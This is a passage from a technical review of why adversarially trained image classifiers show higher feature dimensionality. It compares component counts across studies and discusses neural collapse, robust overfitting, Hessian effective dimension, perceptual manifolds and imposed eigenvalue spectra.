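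### Spectra of a standard and a robust ResNet-50

Canatar and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one at 16 stages of processing. They did not give a component count or participation ratio for either network, so there is no value to compare with 12 or 143. They reported that the "error mode dimension" was often lower for the adversarially trained network. That quantity measures how the error in predicting brain responses is spread over the eigenvectors, not the dimension of the features.

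One of their experiments does suggest that the difference between the two spectra matters. They combined the eigenvalues of one network with the eigenvectors of the other and calculated how well each combination would predict activity in an early visual area. The source of the eigenvalues made almost no difference in the first eight stages but had a noticeable effect in the last eight.

The spectra also depended strongly on the input images. When the inputs were 135 pictures of textures, the eigenvalues of a robust ResNet-50 fell off more slowly in early stages than in late ones. With the same weights but 3,200 pictures of objects as inputs, they fell off more slowly in the late stages.

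### The measurements side by side

In the table, "adversarial" means adversarial training and "κ" the component count at the stated share of the variance.

| Study | Model | Data | Measure | Standard value | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | ResNet-18, 512 features | CIFAR-10 (from context), images not specified | κ at 95% | 12 | 143 (TRADES) |
| Bashivan and colleagues | ResNet-18, 512 features | CIFAR-10, test images | κ at 99% | 70 | 75 (adversarial), 70 (TRADES), 12 (AFD) |
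| Bashivan and colleagues | ResNet-18, 512 features | CIFAR-100, test images | κ at 99% | 376 | 440 (adversarial), 339 (TRADES), 304 (AFD) |
| Bashivan and colleagues | ResNet-18, 64 features | MNIST, test images | κ at 99% | 9 | 9 (adversarial), 14 (TRADES), 9 (AFD) |
| Cisse and colleagues | Fully connected, last hidden layer of 2,048 units | CIFAR-10 | Share of directions for 99% of the covariance, mean not subtracted | 0.5% | 0.4% (one-step adversarial), 56% (Parseval) |
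| Duan and colleagues | Meta-learned network, 1 shot | miniImageNet, clean images | κ at 90% | 80 | 22 (adversarial loss) |
| Duan and colleagues | Meta-learned network, 5 shots | miniImageNet, clean images | κ at 90% | 157 | 71 (adversarial loss) |
| Canatar and colleagues | ResNet-50, 16 stages | Textures and objects | Eigenvalue spectrum | Plot only | Plot only |
| Huang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Components that keep 99% of clean accuracy | Not measured | 14 (TRADES loss), 42 (with feature alignment), 11 (with generated images), 15 (with both) |

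### What the differences in method can explain

The different thresholds could explain the whole difference between the two standard ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, since the same spectrum can reach 95% of the variance with 12 components and 99% with 70. They cannot explain the difference between the TRADES networks, so something else must have differed between the two experiments. Because raising the threshold never lowers the count, the network with 143 components at 95% must have at least 143 at 99%, which is more than twice the 70 that Bashivan and colleagues found.

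A 99% threshold could still have hidden a gap in their results. If one network has a few dominant directions and the other has a flatter spectrum, both could need 70 components at 99%, while at 95% the first needs 12 and the second almost 70. Similarly, the 90% threshold in the meta-learning study could have missed a long tail of weak directions in the robust features. The agreement with other estimation methods makes this less likely.

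The choice of images could also have widened the gap between 12 and 143. If Ramesh and colleagues used training images, κ would have been lower for the standard network, because such networks usually fit their training images almost perfectly. A TRADES network fits its training images less closely, so its count would probably have fallen less. But training images would not explain why their TRADES count was higher than the one Bashivan and colleagues measured on test images. Perturbed inputs might explain this, if the attack scattered the features in additional directions.

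The effect of normalisation is harder to assess. Bashivan and colleagues added a layer that normalises the features before the final linear layer, but they do not specify which kind of normalisation it uses or whether they counted components before or after it. If the layer gives every unit the same variance, it would tend to raise a low count and could have narrowed the gap between standard and robust networks. The Parseval study did not subtract the mean. If the activations are never negative, as with ReLU units, the mean can dominate the spectrum, which could have hidden a difference between standard and adversarial training.

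The two networks in the EasyCore paper also differed in their training settings. Ramesh and colleagues list 300 epochs (passes through the training data) for standard training and 100 for TRADES. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, was 0.0005 for standard training and 0.0002 for TRADES. Both differences could have made the standard network's features more compact. Cisse and colleagues observed that adding weight decay left the weight matrices with few large singular values, especially in the higher layers, which suggests a low-rank structure. Bashivan and colleagues used a weight decay of only 0.0001, which may be another reason their standard network had 70 components. Some of the twelvefold gap may therefore come from these settings and not from the adversary. Running standard training with the TRADES settings, and measuring both networks on the same images, would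 show how much.

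## Neural collapse and within-class variation as an explanation of the gap

A standard ResNet-18 may need only 12 components because its features cluster tightly around ten class centres. If robust training leaves more variation within each class, κ rises even if the extra directions don't help the network. Research on neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to converge to a single point late in training, helps show when to expect this rise.

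### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image datasets and continued after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. They call this stage the terminal phase. The training error is already zero, but the loss can still fall because the network can become more confident. Four changes took place in the penultimate-layer features and the final layer:

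- **Variability collapse (NC1).** The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- **Simplex arrangement (NC2).** Measured from the overall mean, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees.
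- **Self-duality (NC3).** The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- **Nearest class centre (NC4).** The network's prediction becomes the class whose mean is closest to the image's features.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in standard networks on two image and two text datasets, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. But Papyan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, and it did collapse. Ramesh and colleagues trained their standard network with similar settings, so we expect its training features to be close to collapse too.

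### Why full collapse leaves nine dimensions

Let *C* now stand for the number of classes, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features. Σ is the sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_B+\Sigma_W,\qquad \Sigma_B=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c m_c^{\top}$$

Here *m*<sub>c</sub> is the mean of class *c* measured from the overall mean, Σ<sub>B</sub> is the covariance between classes, and Σ<sub>W</sub> is the average covariance within them. Under full collapse Σ<sub>W</sub> is zero, so only the class means contribute. If the classes are of equal size, the vectors *m*<sub>c</sub> add up to zero, so each is determined by the others and they span at most *C* − 1 directions.

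The simplex arrangement also makes the variance equal in all these directions. Let each *m*<sub>c</sub> have length *r*. The inner product of two different means is then −*r*²/(*C* − 1), and the matrix of all inner products is

$$G=\frac{C\,r^2}{C-1}\Big(I-\frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big)$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. *G* has one zero eigenvalue, for the direction **1**, and *C* − 1 equal ones. The nonzero eigenvalues of Σ<sub>B</sub> are those of *G* divided by *C*, so each equals *r*²/(*C* − 1). For CIFAR-10, this gives nine directions with one ninth of the variance each. Eight of them explain only 88.9%, so κ is 9 at thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99%, and the participation ratio and effective rank are also 9. Fully collapsed CIFAR-100 features span 99 directions, although κ at 95% is 95.

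A κ of 12 means that the top nine components explain less than 95% of the variance, so more than 5% lies outside them. The TRADES network has a κ of 143, so its last 370 components hold more than 5% of the variance. The 133 components ranked 10th to 142nd are each at least as large as any of those 370, so together they hold at least another 1.8%. The share outside the top nine is therefore at least 6.8%. It could be much higher, but κ alone doesn't establish that.

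### Collapse in adversarially trained and TRADES networks

Su and colleagues tested whether robust networks show neural collapse. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG for 400 epochs, with three runs per setting. They used standard training, adversarial training with ten PGD steps, and TRADES with a penalty weight of 6. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

The standard networks collapsed on clean training images, as expected. Attacking an image moved its features away from their own class mean and close to the direction of another class mean. This suggests that κ would not be much higher for a standard network if it were measured on attacked images, since many of the features would still lie near the same nine directions. However, the attacked features did vary more in length and exact position than the clean ones.

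Adversarial training also produced neural collapse. The networks eventually classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack, and the clean and perturbed features gathered around the corners of the same simplex. The features varied more within each class than in a standard network, especially for perturbed images, but this variation kept shrinking as the loss approached zero. A classifier that picked the nearest class mean was also robust on the training images.

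TRADES did not lead to collapse, although both terms of its loss approached zero. Within-class variation was about ten times as large as under adversarial training, for both clean and perturbed images, and the class means did not approach a simplex even well into the terminal phase. Su and colleagues found the same contrast with the VGG network, on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. They conclude that robust classification does not require collapse. It does not require avoiding collapse either, at least on the training images, since the adversarially trained networks collapsed and were still robust on those images.

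These results do not translate directly into values of κ. Su and colleagues measured variability collapse by

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W\big)$$

The symbol † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. The measure therefore includes within-class variation only along the nine directions of the class means, not in the other 503. In the earlier made-up example, if all the variance along the nine class directions comes from differences between class means, this measure is zero for both networks, even though κ at 95% is 9 for one and 261 for the other. An adversarially trained network that has collapsed by this measure probably has a κ near 9 on its training images, but we would have to measure κ to be certain.

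Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, used a measure that is easier to relate to κ. They divided the total within-class variance by the total variance between the class means. If this ratio is at most 1/19, the class means account for at least 95% of the variance and κ at 95% cannot exceed 9. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. No test set they tried collapsed with any architecture. When they stopped each network at the same training loss, more training data reduced the variation on test images and increased it on training images.

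Su and colleagues also found that features did not collapse on test images after standard training, and were even further from collapse after robust training. On perturbed test images, the robust networks' features did not form a simplex, and robust accuracy was below 40%. An adversarially trained network can therefore fit its training set robustly with features gathered around ten points, but it is much less robust on new images, where its features are more spread out.

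Some methods impose a similar geometry to make networks more robust. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) describes layer-by-layer training that keeps classes compact and well separated, and reports that this makes networks robust to attacks. *3D-ANC* (2025) aims for equal angles between class centres in networks that recognise three-dimensional shapes. For datasets in which some classes have few examples, *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty that pushes the final layer's weight vectors towards a simplex, arguing that a larger angle between classes guarantees a larger robust margin. If compact classes can help robustness, a high κ is unlikely to be a general requirement for it.

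### What this implies for the count of 143

Ramesh and colleagues compared standard training with TRADES, the only one of the three methods that did not produce neural collapse in the experiments of Su and colleagues. The objective alone could therefore explain part of the gap. PGD adversarial training with the same budget might have given a much lower κ on training images if it ran for long enough.

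The shorter training of the TRADES network is another possible cause. Ramesh and colleagues first cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and trained for only 25 epochs after that, whereas Su and colleagues trained for 300 epochs after their first cut. The shorter run probably ended before the network fitted its perturbed training images, leaving variation within each class that longer training might have removed.

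These causes would not mean that the network needs more capacity. A network can have a high κ because its objective does not pull the features of each class together, or because training stopped before that happened. To show that the network needs the extra directions, we would have to remove or prevent the variation in them and find that robustness falls.

### Why practical adversarial training stops early

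Robust networks in ordinary use rarely reach the terminal phase, because long adversarial training makes them less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the share of test images misclassified under attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. With TRADES, the error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

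The usual remedy is early stopping, which means using the network saved at the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that with early stopping alone, PGD adversarial training matched the published TRADES result, and that other remedies rarely did better than early stopping. In standard training, test performance usually keeps improving or stays level, so there is less reason to stop early.

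The usual training procedures therefore often leave the standard network near collapse and the robust one far from it. κ would then be higher for the robust network even if both would end up with nine dimensions after enough training. However, the robust network is also more robust on test images when it is stopped early than when it is trained for longer. Some of its remaining within-class variation might be useful, and further training might remove it.

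### Less confident predictions

A different explanation is that robust training makes a network less confident, which leaves its features less concentrated around the class means. In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) studied a 56-layer ResNet adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 at three strengths. They measured each test image's margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. As the strength increased, the margins concentrated around zero, where the network is undecided between two classes.

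Wen and colleagues trace this to the weights. The singular values of a layer's weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions. In most layers, these factors were more even after stronger adversarial training. A layer with even factors scales small changes by similar amounts in every direction, so an attack changes the prediction less suddenly. The scores of ordinary images also differ less from one another, so more images end up near a decision boundary.

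Evidence from much smaller networks supports the claim that features become more stable. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, compared 45 adversarially trained networks with three standard ones on MNIST, using one-step attacks. They measured how far an attack moved the penultimate-layer features, relative to the typical distance between two clean images. On average, attacks never moved the features of the adversarially trained networks further than those of the standard ones. At the largest attack budget, a sign-based attack moved the features of standard networks by 0.414 and those of networks trained against it by 0.206. They computed these distances after mapping the features into three dimensions, so the results cannot show how many dimensions the original features occupied.

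Both changes that Wen and colleagues found could raise κ. More even singular values preserve variation that a standard network would shrink. The Parseval network is an example, and its features had a very high dimension. Smaller differences between classes give within-class variation a larger share of the total. In the made-up network A, if the variance along the class directions falls by a third and the tail stays the same, κ at 95% rises from 9 to 110.

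But low confidence does not have to raise κ. If the class variance and the tail both shrink by a third, the scores are closer together and κ is still 9. Label smoothing trains a network towards less than full confidence in the correct class, yet Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, note earlier findings that it strengthens neural collapse. The TRADES networks of Su and colleagues had a classification loss near zero on clean training images, so they were almost fully confident on those images, but they did not collapse. Low confidence cannot explain that result, though it may contribute to a high κ on test images or after short training.

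### Richer features

Robust networks may also keep more information about each image than they need to name its class. The main evidence comes from transfer learning, in which a network trained on one dataset supplies the features for another task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained standard and robust networks on ImageNet, then fixed the penultimate-layer features and trained only a linear classifier on top. With robust features, accuracy was 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and 81.16% on CIFAR-100, compared with 81.29% and 60.08% with standard features. Robust features gave higher average accuracy on each of the 12 datasets, though on several by less than a percentage point.

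Salman and colleagues also found that wider robust networks transferred better, while the benefit of width levelled off or reversed for standard networks. They discuss earlier work showing that an image can be approximately reconstructed from a robust network's features. Two images of the same class must then have clearly different features, which adds variation within the class and could raise κ. However, they leave open why robust networks transfer well.

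Later work suggests that weaker collapse may be enough to explain some of robust networks' advantage in transfer. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to separate CIFAR-10 images of animals from images of vehicles, then retrained it to recognise eight individual classes. Versions of the network that had collapsed further on the first task did worse on the second. If all animals share one feature vector, a classifier cannot use it to tell a cat from a horse. In a standard network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, Harun and colleagues compared layers and found a correlation of −0.60 between the degree of collapse and accuracy on new datasets. They also added a term to the loss that pushes neighbouring features apart, which reduced collapse and improved transfer without adversarial training.

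Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they averaged how much each penultimate-layer unit contributed to the class's score. They then compared these averages between classes and added up the positive similarities. For a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10 (36.9% robust accuracy), 25.6 at the most robust epoch (47.8%) and 9.0 at the end of training (42.5%). Standard networks had much lower totals than adversarially trained networks at their most robust epoch.

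Wei and colleagues argue that shared features help robust classification but also raise the scores of wrong classes, so late in training the network can lower its loss by relying on them less. When they trained with soft labels from another network, which spread some probability over similar classes, the total stayed nearly constant and robust overfitting was milder. This suggests that the best epoch comes before the network has discarded some useful information. It does not show that this information accounts for the 143 components, because the measure compares only class averages. The averages of ten classes can span at most nine directions around the overall mean, so a κ far above 9 requires variation between images of the same class.

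### What each explanation predicts for κ

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results. In the table, "incomplete collapse" means that the objective or the length of training leaves within-class variation that the network doesn't particularly need.

| Explanation | Longer training | Larger ε | Different objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete collapse | κ falls towards 9 on training images under adversarial training, but stays higher under TRADES | κ rises at a fixed number of epochs because the fit is worse; the difference shrinks with full training | κ can differ widely between equally robust networks |
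| Less confident predictions | κ falls on training images as confidence grows, and may stay high on test images | κ rises as margins shrink | κ rises with the weight on the TRADES penalty |
| Richer features | κ rises until the most robust epoch and may then fall | κ rises at first, then falls when the budget is large enough to hide useful detail | κ is similar for equally robust networks |

The evidence from comparing training objectives best fits incomplete collapse. Adversarial training and TRADES reach similar robustness, but their features collapse to very different degrees on training images. On test images, Bashivan and colleagues found almost the same number of dimensions for both, and far fewer for their AFD defence, which had about the same robust accuracy as adversarial training. The richer-feature explanation would have to explain how the AFD network could be equally robust with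 so few dimensions.

There are only indirect results for ε, none of which includes a component count. Su and colleagues trained networks with budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 and tested them all on perturbations of 8/255. The perturbed features collapsed more when the training budget was larger, but this partly reflects how well each network resisted that attack. Wei and colleagues found that the peak similarity score fell from 25.6 at a budget of 8/255 to 17.5 at 16/255, as we would expect if large perturbations hide useful features. In the transfer experiments, the best budget varied between datasets and for most was about a tenth of the best budget for CIFAR-10.

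A more direct test would track κ on both training and test images throughout one long run of adversarial training, comparing the most robust epoch with the terminal phase. If κ on the training images fell from over a hundred to about nine while the network remained robust on them, the network would not have needed the extra directions to fit those images robustly. If κ on the test images fell along with robust accuracy, some of the lost variation might have been useful. Removing those directions from the network at its most robust epoch, then running new attacks on the reduced network, would help to show whether that variation was useful.

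## Kinds of dimensionality that fall as robustness rises

Researchers also use "dimension" for quantities that fall as networks become more robust. Hessian-based effective dimensionality counts directions in a network's weight space, and the dimension of a perceptual manifold measures the spread of the images that a network assigns to a class. Neither describes the features, so both can fall while κ rises. Experiments that change the feature spectrum directly are more relevant to κ, and several made networks more robust by reducing the number of dimensions.

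### Parameter space: curvature of the loss

We can treat the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 as one point in a space with 11 million dimensions. The Hessian at that point is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and each eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub> gives the curvature of the loss in one direction. If the curvature is high, a small move in that direction changes the loss a lot, so the data determine the weights closely there. If it is near zero, the weights can move without much effect. The effective dimensionality is

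$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

where *z* is a positive constant. A direction with curvature far above *z* adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction with curvature far below *z* adds almost nothing. For eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and a *z* of 1, the sum is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5.

Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, interpret this sum as the number of parameters that a model uses to make predictions. This is close to the idea of capacity in use, and closer than κ, because it concerns the weights themselves. They computed it from the loss on test images for a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets. They compared standard training, adversarial training, TRADES and a related method called MART, each with and without two additions, which were more training data and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Before each update, AWP shifts the weights as well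 as the images in the direction that raises the loss.

| Network | Average fall in *N*<sub>eff</sub> with AWP | With AWP and extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| WideResNet-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| WideResNet-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

In nearly all cases, the network with standard training and neither addition had the highest effective dimensionality. A decrease of 10 in *N*<sub>eff</sub> was associated with an increase of about 5.5 percentage points in the share of clean accuracy that a network kept under attack. The straight-line fit explained at least 73% of the variation for each architecture, but Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, mainly poorly trained models, before plotting. They also note that they tested only smaller models and that a correlation does not show that lower dimensionality causes robustness.

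The percentages are weak evidence about adversarial training itself, because they describe the effect of adding AWP. AWP trains the network against shifted weights, which favours regions where the loss is flat, and a flat loss has small Hessian eigenvalues. AWP should therefore lower *N*<sub>eff</sub> whether or not it makes the network more robust.

The measure also depends on the scale of the weights. In a network with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity, doubling the weights in a layer just before the normalisation leaves the network's outputs unchanged but cuts the curvature along those weights to a quarter, so *N*<sub>eff</sub> falls. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different values, and some differences between training methods may come from weight decay. The participation ratio, unlike *N*<sub>eff</sub>, does not change when all eigenvalues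 shrink by the same factor.

Khachaturov and Mullins also measured pretrained models from several families, most of them trained without adversarial training. Larger models usually had lower effective dimensionality and were somewhat more robust than smaller ones in the same family. The ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR did not follow the dimensionality trend. Where the trend holds, larger networks use less capacity by this estimate.

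*N*<sub>eff</sub> can fall while κ rises, because some weights may affect only the feature directions that the final layer ignores. Large variation along those directions raises κ, but changing those weights does not affect the loss, so they add nothing to *N*<sub>eff</sub>. Ramesh and colleagues inferred from κ that a robust network uses more of its parameter space, but *N*<sub>eff</sub>, which is measured in parameter space, suggests that it uses less.

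### Input space: the perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured dimension among the images themselves. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as every possible image that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^{3072}:\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

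The set includes any image that passes the threshold, even if it looks like noise to a person. To draw a sample, they start from an image of random pixels and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the log-probability of the class. They clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1 after each step and stop when the probability exceeds 90%. They repeat this from many random images, then compute the participation ratio and TwoNN dimension of the resulting points in pixel space.

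For a standard WideResNet-28-10 with a robust accuracy of 0%, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks, mostly robust models from RobustBench, and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, averaged over the ten classes. The TwoNN estimates also fell, to about 150, compared with about 24 for natural images. The TwoNN estimates are lower bounds, because the method needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows.

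The samples also looked more natural when the dimension was low. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all its samples looked like noise. Another, with 71.07% robust accuracy, produced some recognisable samples of horses, dogs and deer, whose ratios were 140, 133 and 80.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high-dimensional manifolds cause adversarial examples because they come close to every image. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. Two random images differ by an average of 1/6 in the square of each coordinate, or 3,072/6 = 512 in total. A point on a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid can move in *d* directions to reduce that distance. If the ellipsoid is large enough, the expected squared distance is only

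$$\frac{3072-d}{6}$$

This is about 510 for *d* = 10 and 2 for *d* = 3,060. In their simulation, with ellipsoids of limited size, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. In real networks, the squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold also fell, from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds to near zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images were slightly smaller and correlated strongly with those from noise.

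Those distances are much larger than an attacker needs to cover in a robust network. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3.0, and attacks of that size fool even the most robust networks on some images. The attacker only has to make a wrong class the most likely, which can take far less than 90% probability.

The sampling method may also explain part of the correlation. Each sample is a noise image plus the change made by gradient ascent. The noise images alone have a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a tiny change makes a network 90% sure that a noise image is a cat, the samples are almost the original noise and have almost the same participation ratio. If the network needs a large change, and the changes for one class resemble each other, the ratio falls. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure how easily the network is fooled.

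Strictly speaking, every non-empty perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions, because an image above the threshold stays above it after any small enough change. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions, and that spread depends on where the search starts and stops.

Standard networks often assign at least 95% probability to test images, while robust networks typically assign 60–70% to the ones they classify correctly. The fixed threshold of 90% therefore selects unusually extreme images for a robust network, which could make its samples more alike. For the more robust networks, the search also sometimes needed added noise or momentum, and it failed for two combinations of network and class. Salvatore and colleagues left out models that hide their gradients because sampling would have taken too much computation.

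The trend also holds for the larger images in ImageNet, which have 150,528 values each. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class. More robust models had lower ratios. The experiment used nine classes and a threshold of 80%.

None of this conflicts with a κ of 143, which describes the features of dataset images, not the pixels of generated ones. A network can accept a narrower set of images as cats and still give ordinary cat pictures more varied features.

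### Imposing a spectrum on the features

A third group of experiments concerns the same eigenvalues as κ. Recordings from about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice had shown that the *n*-th largest eigenvalue of their activity was roughly proportional to 1/*n*. This is a power law, with the general form

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

A larger exponent α means a steeper decay and fewer dimensions. The effect on κ is large. For a layer of 2,000 units whose whole spectrum follows a power law, the values are:

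| α | κ at 95% | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,329 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.4 |

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested whether the mouse-like spectrum makes artificial networks robust. They added a penalty to the loss that pushed the eigenvalues from the tenth onwards towards a 1/*n* decay, and trained only on clean MNIST digits. With the penalty, a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units was much more robust to one-step and PGD attacks than the same network without it. It also had a much higher dimension, measured by the number of components that explain 90% of the variance. Robustness and feature dimension also rose together in the comparison by Ramesh and colleagues.

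But when Nassar and colleagues forced the second of three hidden layers to have an almost flat spectrum, the highest-dimensional case, the network became less robust. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, a 1/*n* spectrum in the last hidden layer alone did not improve robustness, but applying the spectral penalty to every layer did. In a convolutional network, applying it to the last layer was enough. Penalizing how much the loss changes with the input improved robustness more than the spectral penalty did, without producing a 1/*n* spectrum.

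In *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022) varied the exponent and found that steeper spectra often made networks more robust. Fully connected networks on MNIST were most robust at exponents of about 2 to 3. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was most robust at an exponent of about 3, although its clean accuracy was highest at exponents below 1. The same kind of network on MNIST had no clear optimum.

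These experiments used small networks and weak attacks. Gerum and colleagues chose attack budgets that cut accuracy to about half. On CIFAR-10 that budget was 0.01 (about 2.6/255), about a third of the usual 8/255. A network that keeps half its accuracy at that budget is much less robust than the adversarially trained networks discussed earlier.

Both studies found that changing the feature spectrum can change robustness, but they differ on the direction. Nassar and colleagues' penalty increased the number of dimensions, whereas most of Gerum and colleagues' robust networks had steeper spectra and therefore fewer dimensions. Differences in activation functions and penalties may explain the disagreement. Gerum and colleagues' results conflict with the idea that robust networks need a high κ, but they don't show that Ramesh and colleagues measured κ wrongly, since neither study of power laws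 used adversarial training.

An earlier study found that networks with good accuracy tended to have an exponent near 1, but Gerum and colleagues found that forcing the exponent to 1 did not reliably improve performance. Similarly, finding a high κ in robust networks does not show that raising κ would make a network robust.

### Dimensionality in early layers

Leavitt and Morcos changed feature dimension indirectly, by controlling how selectively each unit responds to one class. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average response to its preferred class, μ<sub>max</sub>, with its average response to the rest, μ<sub>rest</sub>:

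$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\mathrm{rest}}}$$

The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They added the average index to the loss, with a weight that could encourage or discourage selectivity.

Networks with higher selectivity were more robust to adversarial attacks but less robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur. They also had a lower κ at 95% in roughly the first nine layers of a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and throughout a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Lower selectivity also made the features more sensitive to small input changes, so dimension may not be why the less selective networks were more vulnerable to attack.

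PGD adversarial training raised selectivity in both architectures, and stronger perturbations raised it more. If selectivity and dimension are linked in the same way in adversarially trained networks, adversarial training should lower the dimension of early layers. Leavitt and Morcos also cite earlier studies in which adversarial training reduced the rank of weight matrices and features, and forcing them to be low-rank sometimes improved robustness.

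These findings are the most direct evidence against the view that adversarial training generally spreads features over more dimensions, but they are compatible with a higher κ in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18. An adversarially trained network could remove variation in its early layers that small perturbations would exploit, and still have more variation within each class in its penultimate layer than a standard network. Measuring κ in every layer of both networks would test this.

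### How a layer's dimension affects adversarial training

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, treat dimension as a cause of the effects of adversarial training. They wanted to explain why this training makes image networks much more robust but less accurate on clean inputs, while language models such as BERT, which encode a whole text for classification, gain less robustness and lose little or no accuracy.

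Their explanation depends on whether adversarial examples lie on or off the data manifold, the region that ordinary examples occupy. Training on adversarial examples off the manifold is supposed to improve robustness, and training on those on the manifold is supposed to improve accuracy on new data. A perturbation is more likely to leave the manifold if the data in a layer occupy few of the available dimensions. For example, if the data locally fill 20 of a layer's 768 dimensions, a random perturbation has on average 97% of its squared length outside those 20. If the data fill 400, the share is 48%.

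An earlier version of the paper, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, gives the measurements in more detail. They divided each layer's TwoNN dimension by the layer's width. This ratio was lowest in the early layers of three image networks and three text-generating language models, but in the last layers of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa. Standard adversarial training perturbs the input, so its examples should lie mostly off the manifold in image networks and mostly on it in BERT. This matches the difference in results, although image and text models also differ in many other ways.

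If this explanation is right, it makes sense to perturb the layer with the lowest dimension, which in BERT is the last layer before the classifier. Altinisik and colleagues froze everything before that point and adversarially trained only the part after it. On Yelp reviews, average accuracy under three word-substitution attacks rose from 8.0% to 75.9%, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.0%. When they perturbed different layers of BERT in turn, robustness rose with the depth of the layer.

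This account is compatible with a rise in κ, since it concerns where to perturb a network, not whether adversarial training changes its dimension. But the experiment with frozen layers separates robustness from κ, because accuracy under attack rose by 68 points while the features entering the trained part, and therefore their κ, stayed exactly the same. Some of that gain may not be real robustness, because word-substitution attacks choose words by how much they change the model's probabilities, and a classifier with extreme probabilities can make that search less effective. Altinisik and colleagues also acknowledge that training only the last layer is not enough for every kind of model.

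### When a few directions are enough

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, proved that robust prediction can need no more directions than standard prediction. They study multi-index models, in which the target *y* depends on an input with *d* coordinates only through *k* directions:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]=g(\langle u_1,x\rangle,\dots,\langle u_k,x\rangle)$$

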